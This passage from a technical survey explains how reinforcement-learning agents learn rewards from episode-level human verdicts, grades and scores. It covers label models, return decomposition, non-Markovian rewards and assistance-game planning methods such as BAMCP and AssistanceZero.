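The slope matters because it measures how much the label probabilities change with the return. Suppose the candidates put an episode's return at 6 and 8. Both make a good label more than 99% likely, so one good label raises the probability of 8 only from 0.5 to 0.5005. It would take 1,027 good labels in a row to raise it to 0.9. A bad label would be much stronger evidence, favouring 6 by 7.4 to 1, but even if the return is 6, a bad label comes only about once in 404 episodes. Labels saturate in the same way among very poor episodes, which nearly always earn "bad".

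Chatterji and colleagues measure this with a curvature constant, $\kappa$, the largest value of $1/\mu'$ over all trajectories and all weights of length at most $B$. Since $1/\mu'(z) = e^z + e^{-z} + 2$, $\kappa$ grows roughly as $e^B$. Their regret bound contains $\sqrt{\kappa}$, which is about 55 when $B = 8$.

Du and colleagues proved that this exponential factor is largely unavoidable. They cut each episode of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments and give each segment its own verdict. If no per-step reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, their regret bound contains the factor $\exp(H r_{\max}/2m)$, and they constructed problems on which every algorithm's regret grows by nearly that factor. For ten steps with rewards of at most 1, the factor is 148 with one verdict per episode and 2.7 with five. Summed scores have no such factor, because the size of a scoring error doesn't depend on how good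 the episode was. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, found the same contrast for large problems where rewards depend on known features.

These are worst cases, and they assume that the person's dividing line stays at a return of zero. If the person says "good" with probability $\mu(G - 7)$, episodes worth 6 and 8 are labelled "good" 27% and 73% of the time, so a single label separates them well. People may move their line in this way. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, cite research on how people recalibrate their standards over time, and they let the rating categories change as an agent improves. An agent with a fixed label model would misread such a shift, taking the first bad labels after the standard rises as evidence that its behaviour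 was worse than it had estimated.

### Grades

Grades can reduce saturation by drawing several dividing lines at once. In the ordered-logit model that Baur and colleagues use, the person perceives the return with some random error and reports the band it falls in. With grades from 0 to $K-1$ and dividing lines $c_1 < \dots < c_{K-1}$,

$$P(y = k \mid \tau, r) = \mu\big(c_{k+1} - G(\tau)\big) - \mu\big(c_k - G(\tau)\big),$$

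where $c_0 = -\infty$ and $c_K = \infty$. The lines need not be evenly spaced. With lines at 0, 3 and 7, the top grade distinguishes returns of 6 and 8 as well as the stricter verdict did, and the other lines still separate poorer episodes.

Elahi and colleagues use a different model, the softmax, which gives every grade its own weights:

$$P(y = i \mid \tau) = \frac{\exp(w_i^\top \phi(\tau))}{\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}\exp(w_j^\top\phi(\tau))}.$$

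With two grades, the softmax is the logistic model with $w = w_1 - w_0$. With more, it is flexible but does not build in the order of the grades. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) criticises an earlier rating method for a similar fault, since its training penalty treats each grade as a separate category. If the person gave a 0, the penalty for predicting grade 5 is no larger than for predicting grade 1. The softmax also has more parameters to learn. With seven features and six grades it has 42 weights, whereas the ordered model needs seven weights and five dividing lines.

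Neither model gives an exact formula for the updated belief, though the Gaussian approximation carries over. Elahi and colleagues keep only the best-fitting weights and a margin of error. In each episode, their algorithm, K-UCBVI, does the following:

1. It fits the weights to all the grades so far by maximum likelihood.
2. It predicts the expected grade of every possible trajectory, adds a bonus for uncertainty and caps the result at $K-1$.
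3. It follows the policy with the highest average capped prediction and receives a new grade.

Let $B$ bound the length of all the weights joined into one vector, and let $L = \log K + 2B$. Elahi and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret over $N$ episodes is at most

$$\frac{32K e^{8B}}{\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{N L^2}{2}\log\frac{12N}{\delta}} \;+\; 4K\sqrt{N\log\frac{18N\log N}{\delta}}.$$

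This grows only slightly faster than $\sqrt N$, but the constant is severe: $e^{8B}$ is already about 3,000 when $B = 1$.

The bound also divides by $\lambda$, a measure of how varied the labelled trajectories are. Elahi and colleagues assume $\lambda$ is positive, but as defined it is zero, because adding the same vector to every $w_i$ leaves all the grade probabilities unchanged, so no amount of data can determine the weights completely. Fixing one $w_i$ at zero solves that problem. However, $\lambda$ would still be zero when there are several features, because it is the minimum over all episodes, including the first, when there is only one trajectory and it is not enough to determine their weights. A usable guarantee would need a starting set of varied episodes, or regularisation, which Elahi and colleagues suggest for such cases.

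The bonus does little to produce that variety. In each episode it is the same for every trajectory, so it affects the choice of policy only through the cap. Chatterji and colleagues' algorithm instead gives a larger bonus to trajectories with unfamiliar features.

### The grid-world test

Elahi and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm in an 8 × 8 grid. The agent had 50 steps to collect three coins and reach a goal while avoiding a danger square it could not leave once it entered. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.91. Ending in the danger square earned the lowest grade, each coin raised the grade by a level, and collecting all three and reaching the goal earned the top grade. The researchers fitted softmax weights to these rules and drew the grades from the fitted model. The agent had access to seven features of each trajectory: its final distances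 from the goal and the danger square, whether it ended on either, and whether it had collected each coin.

Finding the best policy exactly would have been too hard, so the agent considered only policies that depend on the current state. It improved them with REINFORCE, a method that makes actions more likely if they occur in trajectories with high predicted grades. The researchers replaced the theoretical bonus with $10/\sqrt n$ after $n$ episodes. With four grades, this bonus is so large for the first 11 episodes that every trajectory reaches the cap and looks equally good.

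Elahi and colleagues report that the agent learned an optimal policy with both four and six grades over 20 runs of 6,000 episodes. Replacing some grades with random ones slowed learning, and replacing more slowed it further. The test shows that the method can work when the label model is right and the features already describe what matters. The published runs include no comparison with two-level verdicts, so they don't show that grades are better.

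### A likely "good" and a high return

An agent that treats the label as its goal, as in the work of Chatterji and colleagues and Elahi and colleagues, can choose differently from one that maximises the return, even if every label is honest. Suppose one policy always returns 1, while another returns 5 or −2 with equal probability.

| | Average return | Chance of "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
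| 5 or −2 | 1.5 | 0.56 |

An agent that maximises return takes the gamble, but one that maximises good verdicts takes the sure 1, because raising the return from 1 to 5 adds much less to the chance of "good" than lowering it from 1 to −2 takes away.

The preference can reverse within an episode. Suppose the agent faces the same choice at the last step after earning −5. Taking the sure 1 brings the total to −4, which gives a 1.8% chance of a "good" label. The gamble gives a 25% chance because it might bring the total up to 0. The best action therefore depends on the rewards so far as well as the current state, which is why Chatterji and colleagues' best policy may be non-Markovian. Du and colleagues avoid this by maximising the return and using labels only as evidence about the rewards. Their agent would take the gamble in both cases, and ordinary planning methods can find its policy.

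### How much people's labels convey

A verdict can carry at most one bit of information, and a grade with $K$ levels can carry at most $\log_2 K$ bits, which is 2 for four levels and 2.6 for six. The actual amount depends on the label model and on what the agent already believes. In the examples above, a verdict carries 0.30 bits when the candidate returns are 2 and −1, but only 0.0007 bits when they are 6 and 8.

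Finer rating scales help only as far as people can tell the levels apart. Daniel and colleagues preferred numerical ratings to rankings partly because of a review by Miller, which found that people can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits about something that varies in one dimension. That is enough to distinguish about 3 to 15 levels, so much of the apparent precision of a 100-point score is probably noise.

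*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined scores from 0 to 100 that people had given to language models' answers. When the same person scored nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs. One person gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A greeting may give people little to judge, so scores for robot episodes that visibly succeed or fail should be steadier.

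People also use rating scales differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) studied experts' aesthetic judgements and found that their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. Individual experts gave the highest or lowest score between 10% and 81% of the time. In Kharyal and colleagues' study, eight people rated clips of simulated robots and chose to use between 4 and 12 rating levels. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns under the benchmark's own reward, although some of that variation may reflect real preferences that the benchmark leaves out. Agents trained on these ratings still did almost as well as agents trained on simulated ratings.

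The experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* agreed more when they compared two items than when they scored one at a time. But comparisons are also noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and favoured the same answer in only 68% of 75 cases.

The learner can also treat the person's labeling habits as unknown. *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback* (He, Chen and An, 2020) did this for feedback on single actions, where trainers could respond positively, negatively or not at all. The method estimated both which actions each trainer preferred and how that trainer's responses varied. For episode labels, the unknowns could include the cutoffs between grades and the size of the random errors.

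Performance can drop when the label model makes wrong assumptions about errors in the labels. Baur and colleagues added noise to simulated ratings without adjusting the label model. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 a nearly optimal one, performance fell from 41 to 30 in one grid world and from 59 to 30 in another, though results varied widely across the ten runs. Combining the noisy ratings with three other kinds of feedback prevented most of the loss.

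## Dividing one label among the steps of an episode

To work out how an episode's score divides among its steps, the agent has to combine that score with the scores of other episodes. The simplest method treats each scored episode as one equation and solves all the equations together.

### Regressing scores on visit counts

Efroni and colleagues describe an episode by the number of times it visited each state-action pair. With $n$ pairs, episode $l$ gives a vector $d_l$ of $n$ counts, and the unknown per-step rewards form a vector $r$ of the same length. The score is then

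$$y_l = d_l^\top r + \varepsilon_l,$$

where $\varepsilon_l$ is random error. After $k$ episodes, the estimator picks the rewards that minimise

$$\sum_{l=1}^{k} \big(y_l - d_l^\top r\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert r \rVert^2.$$

The last term, with $\lambda > 0$, is regularisation. Setting the derivative to zero gives the closed form

$$\hat r_k = M_k^{-1} \sum_{l=1}^{k} d_l\, y_l, \qquad M_k = \lambda I + \sum_{l=1}^{k} d_l d_l^\top.$$

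This is the Gaussian update for numerical scores, with visit counts as the features. If the scoring error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the agent starts with independent beliefs about the rewards, each with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2/\lambda$, then its updated belief has mean $\hat r_k$ and covariance $\sigma^2 M_k^{-1}$.

The counts come from what happened in the episode, so the agent can compute them without knowing the transition probabilities. Efroni and colleagues point out that this matters when the agent is still learning the transitions. If it instead used the counts it expected from its policy, errors in its transition model would also distort its reward estimate.

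Suppose there are three state-action pairs, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and a person scores three two-step episodes without error.

| Episode visits | Score |
|---|---|
| $x$ and $y$ | 5 |
| $y$ and $z$ | 3 |
| $x$ and $z$ | 4 |

The scores add up to 12 and each pair is counted twice, so $x + y + z = 6$. Subtracting each score from 6 gives $z = 1$, $x = 3$ and $y = 2$. No episode showed any of these values on its own. The regularised estimator with $\lambda = 0.1$ gives $x = 2.86$, $y = 1.95$ and $z = 1.04$, and its small errors shrink as more episodes are added.

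Real scores contain errors, so the agent also needs to know how far off the estimate might be. Efroni and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all $k$ at once,

$$(r - \hat r_k)^\top M_k\, (r - \hat r_k) \le \ell_k^2, \qquad \ell_k = \sqrt{\frac{nH}{4}\log\frac{1 + kH^2/\lambda}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\lambda n},$$

if every per-step reward lies between 0 and 1. The rewards that satisfy this inequality fill an ellipsoid centred on the estimate. It is narrow in directions that the scored episodes measured often and long in directions they hardly measured. For any list of weights $v$, it implies

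$$\big|v^\top r - v^\top \hat r_k\big| \le \ell_k \sqrt{v^\top M_k^{-1} v}.$$

This is a margin of error for a single reward if $v$ selects one state-action pair, and for a policy's value if $v$ holds that policy's expected visit counts. The margin for a policy's value can be used in exploration rules to choose what to try next.

The margin is conservative. With three pairs, two-step episodes, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = H$ (the value Efroni and colleagues use), the margin for a single reward is 2.9 after one episode of each kind, wider than the whole range from 0 to 1. It falls to 0.19 after a thousand episodes of each kind.

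The likelihood fits for verdicts and grades can also use visit counts as features, but the episodes still have to contain different combinations of steps.

### When the split stays ambiguous

If the person had scored only the first two episodes, every set of rewards of the form

$$(x, y, z) = (3 + t,\; 2 - t,\; 1 + t)$$

would fit, since the first two rewards always sum to 5 and the last two to 3. Repeating these episodes would reduce the effect of scoring errors but would never reveal $t$. In general, the data cannot detect a change $u$ in the rewards if $d_l^\top u = 0$ for every scored episode. Here $u = (1, -1, 1)$.

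The least-squares formula still gives an answer. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, this answer approaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared rewards, about (2.33, 2.67, 0.33), which wrongly ranks $y$ above $x$. A full belief has the same mean under the prior above, but it also includes the uncertainty along $u$, where the rewards could together be far from that mean.

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on which episodes the agent can choose. If it can only visit $x$ and $y$ or visit $y$ and $z$, the first option is worth 5 and the second 3 for every $t$, so the ambiguity doesn't affect its choice. If it can also visit $x$ and $z$, that option is worth $4 + 2t$, which is the best of the three when $t$ exceeds one half. If the agent can visit the same pair twice, the least-squares answer leads it to visit $y$ twice, because the predicted reward of 5.33 is higher than for any other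 episode. This earns only 4, while visiting $x$ twice would earn 6.

The general condition is that the change $u$ must add the same amount to the value of every available policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, state that for any kind of feedback and any use of the reward, ambiguity does no harm if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same outcome.

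Some ambiguity about the reward for each step remains even if the person scores every possible episode without error. Suppose a robot always picks up a cup and later puts it down. Rewards of 2 for picking it up and 5 for putting it down give the same total as rewards of 4 and 3. This is an example of potential shaping, which gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. In the example, $\Phi$ is 2 while the robot holds the cup and 0 otherwise. Over an episode, the changes add up to the potential of the last state minus that of the first, so the return stays the same if both are zero.

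*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a converse for rewards that may depend on the next state: two reward functions give equal returns to every trajectory from a start state exactly when they differ by potential shaping that is zero at that state. An agent that watches an expert instead of receiving scores has a similar problem. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, with a finite horizon, the expert's behaviour fixes the reward only up to potential shaping and changes to steps that never occur. Here the potential need not be zero at the start, so the overall level of the return is also unknown.

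Shaping is harmless as long as the possible episodes stay the same. Suppose a later task lets the robot either pick up the cup and stop while still holding it, or do a different job worth 3. Picking up the cup and stopping is worth 2 under the first pair of rewards and 4 under the second. The robot should therefore do the other job if the first pair is right and pick up the cup if the second is, but it can't tell from the old scores which pair is right.

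### Learning the division with a network

A table of visit counts is useful only if episodes revisit the same state-action pairs, but a robot's camera almost never records the same image twice. Return decomposition replaces the table with a fitted function that can generalise between similar steps. In its direct form, a neural network $\hat r_\theta(s,a)$ predicts a reward for each step, and training adjusts the network until its predictions for each episode add up to that episode's score.

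With 1,000 steps in an episode, every comparison with a score takes 1,000 predictions. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, reduce the cost by predicting rewards for a random sample of $K$ steps out of $T$ and multiplying their sum by $T/K$. The estimate of the total is right on average, but the sampling adds a term to the expected loss:

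$$T^2 \cdot \text{Var}\big[\hat r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\big] \cdot \frac{1}{K}\left(1 - \frac{K-1}{T-1}\right),$$

where the variance is taken over the steps of the episode. Training therefore favours rewards that change little within an episode. When $K = T$ the extra term disappears. When $K = 1$ the method becomes uniform redistribution, which gives each step an equal share of the score and then averages the shares that a state-action pair has received.

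For the three scored episodes above, uniform redistribution gives $x$, $y$ and $z$ rewards of 2.25, 2 and 1.75. The order is right, but the differences are a quarter of their true size, because each pair also gets credit for the other pairs in its episode. Trading these rewards off against speed or energy could therefore easily give the wrong result.

Regularisation also selects an answer when several fit the scores. With only the first two episodes, a very small penalty on variation within an episode selects $t = 0$, which happens to be the true value, whereas the penalty on reward size selected $t = -2/3$. The scores don't determine either choice, because they would have been the same if the true rewards had been 4, 1 and 2.

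Ren and colleagues tested their method on simulated walking robots, hiding the usual per-step rewards and giving the agent only their sum at the end. Over 30 runs per task, sampling $K = 64$ steps from episodes of up to 1,000, the method generally learned faster and reached better policies than uniform redistribution. Removing the variance term made results worse in most tasks, so a preference for smooth rewards seems to help when there are far fewer scores than steps. Sampling more than 64 steps clearly helped only in the task with the longest average episodes. The scores in these tests were sums of per-step rewards, but a person's judgement of an episode may not be such a sum.

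### Credit from changes in a prediction

An older form of return decomposition assigns credit when the expected outcome changes. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trains an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence in order and has a memory, to predict the final return after every step. Each step's reward is the change in that prediction. Suppose a robot has to carry a glass across a room. The predicted return is 5 at first, 8 after the robot grips the glass firmly, still 8 after it crosses the room and 2 after it bumps into a table. The grip receives +3, the crossing 0 and the bump −6. A final correction accounts for any remaining prediction error, so that the total matches the real return.

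Each episode keeps its total reward, so even a poor division leaves the optimal policies unchanged. A better division speeds up learning. The ideal one gives each step the change in expected return, so the reward for an action is never delayed. Ren and colleagues' method does not guarantee the same optimal policies, because it trains the agent only on the predicted rewards, and errors in their sum can change which policy looks best.

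The resulting rewards do not measure what the person values at each step. In the video game Bowling, the method assigned reward to the actions that steered the ball towards the pins, although the game awards points for knocking the pins down. The ideal rewards also depend on the agent's current policy, because the policy affects what the agent can expect next. These rewards are useful for improving a policy, but an agent with a belief about the reward shouldn't treat them as observations of $r(s,a)$.

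The network can come to rely on late frames instead of earlier ones. If the last frame shows the final score, the network can predict the return from that frame alone and assign it all the credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this problem explaining away, and reduce it by giving the network the differences between consecutive frames.

On small artificial tasks, the method's advantage over standard algorithms grew as the delay got longer. Its final score, averaged over three runs, was higher than that of the standard algorithm PPO on 29 of 52 Atari games and lower on the rest. It learned faster on 32 of the games and more slowly on the rest. The gains were larger in four games chosen for their long delays, so the method seems most useful where delay is the main difficulty. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that prediction errors can create spurious rewards.

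Researchers have since applied the idea to language models, whose reasoning often earns a single reward for a correct final answer. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026), co-written by RUDDER's senior author, divides the reasoning into segments and measures how much each one changes the model's own probability of a known correct answer and solution. This needs no second network or extra generated text. But it undervalues reasoning that leads to a valid solution missing from the reference set, and the credits can become meaningless if a problem has several very different solutions. It also requires a reference answer, which a robot folding clothes doesn't have.

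An automatic scorer can score partial episodes. *Turns Matter* (2026), which trains models that respond to streaming video, scores each trajectory at every step $t$, keeping the first $t$ actions and replacing the rest with silence. Each action's credit is the difference between successive scores. These credits add up to the full trajectory's score minus the score for silence throughout, even if the score is not a sum of step rewards. A person would have to judge a separate version of the episode for every step, which removes the advantage of needing only one label.

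Other methods use more information about the steps. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) moves reward to the earlier events cited in an explanation of the outcome, keeping the total unchanged. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (2024) divides one rating of a conversation using implicit feedback on parts of it.

Labels that only rank episodes are harder to divide. In *ELO-Rated Sequence Rewards*, Ju, Hei and colleagues (2024) turn comparisons of whole episodes into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players, and divide each change in rating equally among the steps. Their agents outperformed the baselines on four Atari games with episodes of up to 5,000 steps. They report that decomposition methods designed for numerical rewards became unstable on these rankings. The comparisons came from fixed rules instead of people, so the tests did not measure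 how well the method handles inconsistent human labels.

### Finding the frames that earned the label

Some labels describe an event in the episode rather than a total over its steps. For example, "The robot put the banana in the box" means that at least one frame shows the banana in the box. Multiple-instance learning handles such labels. It groups training examples into bags, labels only the bags, and infers labels for the individual examples. Here, each episode is a bag and its frames are the examples.

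Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, used this idea to train a simulated robot arm from recorded video. They had a small set of episodes labelled as successes and a large unlabelled set that mixed successes and failures. Their method works as follows:

1. It guesses that frames after a certain time in a labelled success show the finished task, and that all other frames do not.
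2. It splits the episodes into two halves and trains a classifier on each half.
3. Each classifier relabels the other half, and new classifiers train on the new labels. This step repeats several times.

The exchange between halves stops a classifier from memorising its own first guesses. The initial guess suited these recordings, which ended 20 steps after a success. It would work less well if the important moment could come at any time.

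Konyushkova and colleagues used between 181 and 371 labelled episodes for each of four tasks. Agents that copied the actions in those episodes reached between a third and two thirds of the score of an agent trained on the true reward. The multiple-instance method came much closer, and in several cases nearly matched the agent trained on the true reward. Labelling individual frames achieved similar results with only 16 to 47 episodes, so detailed labels can replace many episode labels if people are willing to provide them. The simulator provided all the labels.

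The learned rewards worked with only one of the two learning algorithms the researchers tried. CRR, which mostly imitates recorded actions and favours those it estimates to be better, performed almost as well as with the true reward. D4PG failed completely with the learned reward, although it had reached reasonable scores on two of the tasks with the true reward. Konyushkova and colleagues suggest that imitation makes CRR less sensitive to errors in the reward.

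### Judgements that depend on earlier events

Suppose a robot carries soup through a kitchen and a hall, and a person scores the delivery 10 if nothing spills and 0 otherwise. If all four outcomes are equally common, a model that adds a fixed reward for the delivery and one for each spill fits these scores best with the values in the last column below.

| Spill in kitchen | Spill in hall | Person's score | Best additive fit |
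|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 | 7.5 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 2.5 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 2.5 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | −2.5 |

The fitted rewards are 7.5 for the delivery and −5 for each spill. More data will not improve the fit, because no fixed rewards can match all four scores. The errors also lead to bad decisions. Before any spill, the robot would reject a precaution that carries a penalty of 7 and is certain to prevent a spill, although a clean delivery scores 10 more than one with a spill. After a spill in the kitchen, it would accept a penalty of up to 5 to avoid another in the hall, although a second spill wouldn't lower the score.

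The repair is to add a memory to the state, here a single yes-or-no value for whether the robot has already spilled. The delivery is then worth 10, a first spill −10 and later spills 0, which matches all four scores. In general, the memory $h$ changes by some rule $\delta$, and the reward depends on it:

$$h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t), \qquad G(\tau) = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}).$$

Once the state includes the memory, the reward again depends only on the current step, so visit counts, least squares and ordinary planning all work on this larger state.

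A larger problem is that the number of rewards to learn grows quickly. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40. One yes-or-no memory doubles this to 80, and ten raise it to 40,960. Storing the whole history would remove the need to choose what to remember, but a ten-step episode has up to $40^{10}$ possible histories, about $10^{16}$. It would also bring back the ambiguity in an extreme form, because a model given the whole episode can assign the entire score to the last step and learn nothing about the others.

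If nobody knows what the memory should contain, the agent has to learn that too. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) treats each episode as a bag of steps labelled with the episode's return, and trains LSTMs to predict the reward at each step. The network's internal state serves as the memory. In one of the paper's five simulated tasks, treasure is worth something only if the agent has first collected a key, but the agent's state contains only its position. The mean squared error in predicting the return was 7.76 without memory and between 0.36 and 0.49 with it.

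The network that predicted the return most accurately, with an error of 0.36, was worse than two others at dividing it among the steps. It predicted only the running total, and Early and colleagues took differences between its successive predictions to find the step rewards, much as RUDDER does. Its error on the step rewards was 0.010, barely better than the 0.011 of the model without memory. The two other networks, which predicted each step's reward directly and added up the predictions, had slightly larger errors on the return but errors of only 0.002 and 0.001 on the step rewards.

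Early and colleagues then gave the learned memory to the agents as part of their state. Agents using the best network did nearly as well as agents given the true reward and memory, and did better on two tasks. Agents given the true reward but no memory did poorly because they could not tell whether they already had the key. The method also tolerated some bad labels. On all but one measure in the four navigation tasks, the researchers had to swap at least 30% of the labels between episodes before the best network did as badly as the memoryless one with clean labels. They did not test the method with human labels.

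The person giving the labels may also have memory. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, model a reader whose reaction to a text depends on an internal state, such as frustration, that earlier passages have changed. They prove that a method that only returns memoryless policies can have regret that grows linearly with the number of episodes. Treating the whole history as the state avoids this, but their regret bound then contains a term that grows exponentially with the horizon. If the internal state follows a fixed rule from a known family, that term becomes polynomial, and the rest of the bound depends on the family's complexity.

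Even when the agent can infer such a state, it has to decide whether the state affects what the person values or only how the person labels. Someone who sees a spill early in a long video may have forgotten it by the end and label the episode "good". If the agent builds this forgetting into the reward, it will learn that early spills don't matter to the person. It can instead build the forgetting into the label model, treat the "good" label as weak evidence about early spills, and keep trying to avoid them.

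## Planning for what later labels will reveal

The simplest way to learn a reward from people's labels and act on it has two stages. Engineers fit a reward model to the labels, and a learning algorithm then maximises that model as if it were the true reward. In the other design, a single policy learns about the reward while acting, and treats the person as part of its environment. Shah and colleagues (2020) compared the two designs in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* and argued for the second.

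The difference appears when useful work can begin before the answer arrives. Suppose a kitchen robot has to make either a cake or avocado toast, and thinks the person is equally likely to want either. Both start from the same dough. Making the dough takes an hour, and finishing either dish takes another hour. The person will be home in an hour to say which they want, and wants to eat an hour after that. The right dish is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, and each hour of delay subtracts 3.

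| Design | What the robot does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Guess now | Makes one dish without asking | 5 |
| Learn, then act | Waits for the answer, then starts the dough | 7 |
| Learn while acting | Makes the dough, hears the answer, finishes the dish | 10 |

The last robot starts a plan without choosing its ending, because it predicts that later labels will arrive in time to guide that choice. Training a policy on a fixed reward model doesn't favor such plans, because it treats the reward as already known. Engineers often refit the reward model as new labels come in, but they still train each new policy as if no more labels will come.

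An assistance game, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, formalizes the second design. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function whose parameters $\theta$ only the person knows. Shah and colleagues showed that if the person responds by a fixed rule, the game reduces to a partially observable process in which $\theta$ is hidden. Learning from episode labels is the special case in which the person's only action is to label each finished episode, and the fixed rule is the label model. Exact planning over belief states is rarely possible, so the assistant usually has to approximate.

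### Searching with one sampled reward at a time

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* gives an approximate method, BAMCP, for unknown transitions. With an unknown reward and episode labels, it would work like this:

1. Draw one candidate reward function from the current belief.
2. Simulate the coming episodes, and after each one draw a label from the label model for that candidate.
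3. Add the total reward under that candidate to a running average for every action the simulation tried.
4. Repeat thousands of times, then take the action with the highest average.

The averages sit in a tree whose branches are possible histories of trajectories and labels. At each branching point $n$, the simulation picks the action that maximises

$$Q(n,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(n)}{N(n,a)}},$$

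where $Q$ is the average so far, $N$ counts visits and $c$ sets how strongly the search favours actions it has rarely tried.

Sampling gives the search the beliefs Bayes' rule would give, so the search never applies the rule inside a simulation. Suppose the courier robot simulates a first garden morning 1,000 times. In about 500 simulations the sampled owner does not mind, and about 450 of those produce a good label. In the other 500 or so the owner minds, and about 50 produce a good label. So about 500 simulations continue down the "good label" branch, and the owner does not mind in about 450 of them, a proportion of 0.9, which is also the probability Bayes' rule gives.

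The simulated robot must choose its actions from the history alone. If it could use the sampled candidate, it would take the garden whenever the owner did not mind and the road otherwise, and would appear to earn 8 a morning without any labels.

With enough simulations, the method's value estimates converge to nearly the best value achievable given the agent's belief. In tests on four standard problems with unknown transitions, it earned more reward than every competing method, with at most 1.5 seconds to plan each step. The margin was narrow on one problem (387.6 against 386) and wide on a large grid task (32.7 against 21.8).

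BAMCP has more difficulty when rewards are hidden. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) studied agents that see the reward for a step only if they query it, which reduces their total reward. BAMCP queried far too rarely. Its search tree covers only the first part of each simulation, and a simpler policy chooses the remaining actions. If that policy doesn't use what the simulated agent has learned, querying appears to have no benefit.

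Suppose the courier robot chooses its first route deliberately and each later one by tossing a coin. If it starts on the road, each later morning averages 3, halfway between the road's 6 and the garden's 0. If it starts in the garden, later mornings average 7 after a good label and −1 after a bad one, which is also 3 overall. Starting in the garden therefore looks 6 worse in total than starting on the road, however many mornings remain.

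Schulze and Evans's remedy, BAMCP++, lets the simple policy learn during the simulation, so that later simulated episodes benefit from earlier observations. It also averages several simulations before expanding the tree. In a problem with two actions that gave a reward 20% and 80% of the time, where each observation subtracted 0.5 from the score, BAMCP did little better than choosing at random. With more than 15 trials, BAMCP++ scored close to an agent that always chose the better action and made three observations. On 25 random problems with five states and three actions, BAMCP++ averaged 60.2, compared with 55.7 for a rule that observes each action a fixed number of times. But with 50 episodes of five steps on a ten-state problem, it scored 32.9 while the rule scored 42.9, because the same number of simulations had to cover a much larger tree.

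Episode labels would probably make this worse. A label helps only in later episodes, so a simulation has to run through several episodes, and use the label well in each, to show the label's value.

### Predicting the goal inside the search

For large problems, a neural network can learn to produce the belief. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that helps people build houses in a version of Minecraft. Only the person sees the plan of the house. The building area is 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, each of ten possible types, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. Placing or breaking a block correctly earns both players +1, and a mistake earns both −1.

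Their method extends AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by combining tree search with a neural network. The network reads the history so far and has four outputs:

- a probability for each action the assistant might take;
- an estimate of the total reward still to come;
- a prediction of the goal, given as probabilities for the block type at each location;
- a prediction of the person's next action.

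AlphaZero needs only the first two, because the rules of chess determine what a move does and who has won. Here the search uses the goal prediction to estimate rewards and the action prediction to simulate the person. Training takes place in simulation, where the true goal is available to correct the network's predictions.

An assistant trained with the standard algorithm PPO barely learned to help. Most blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. Laidlaw and colleagues tested both methods over 1,000 episodes with a simulated person and houses that were not in the training set.

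| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The results were the same with the search switched off after training, so the policy network had learned to act as well without it. In a study, human participants rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than when building alone. If a participant broke one block of a wall that was too tall, the assistant removed others like it.

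Almost every block a person places in this game reveals something about the goal, whereas a labeller gives one judgement after the episode ends. The same architecture could still be used, with the network predicting the reward function instead of the house and the next label instead of the next action. Engineers could train it on simulated labellers, drawing a reward function from the prior and labels from the label model. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch something similar for chatbots. A second language model would judge at the end of a conversation whether the assistant completed the user's task, giving an episode label.

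The goal output would need to change because it gives separate probabilities for each location, whereas episode labels make beliefs about different steps depend on each other.

A network trained on simulated people also depends on how closely the simulation matches real people. Laidlaw and colleagues found that simulated builders trained only to maximise reward built much faster than real people and poorly predicted what real people would do. The most useful simulation combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded episodes from five people.

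### Stopping before an irreversible step

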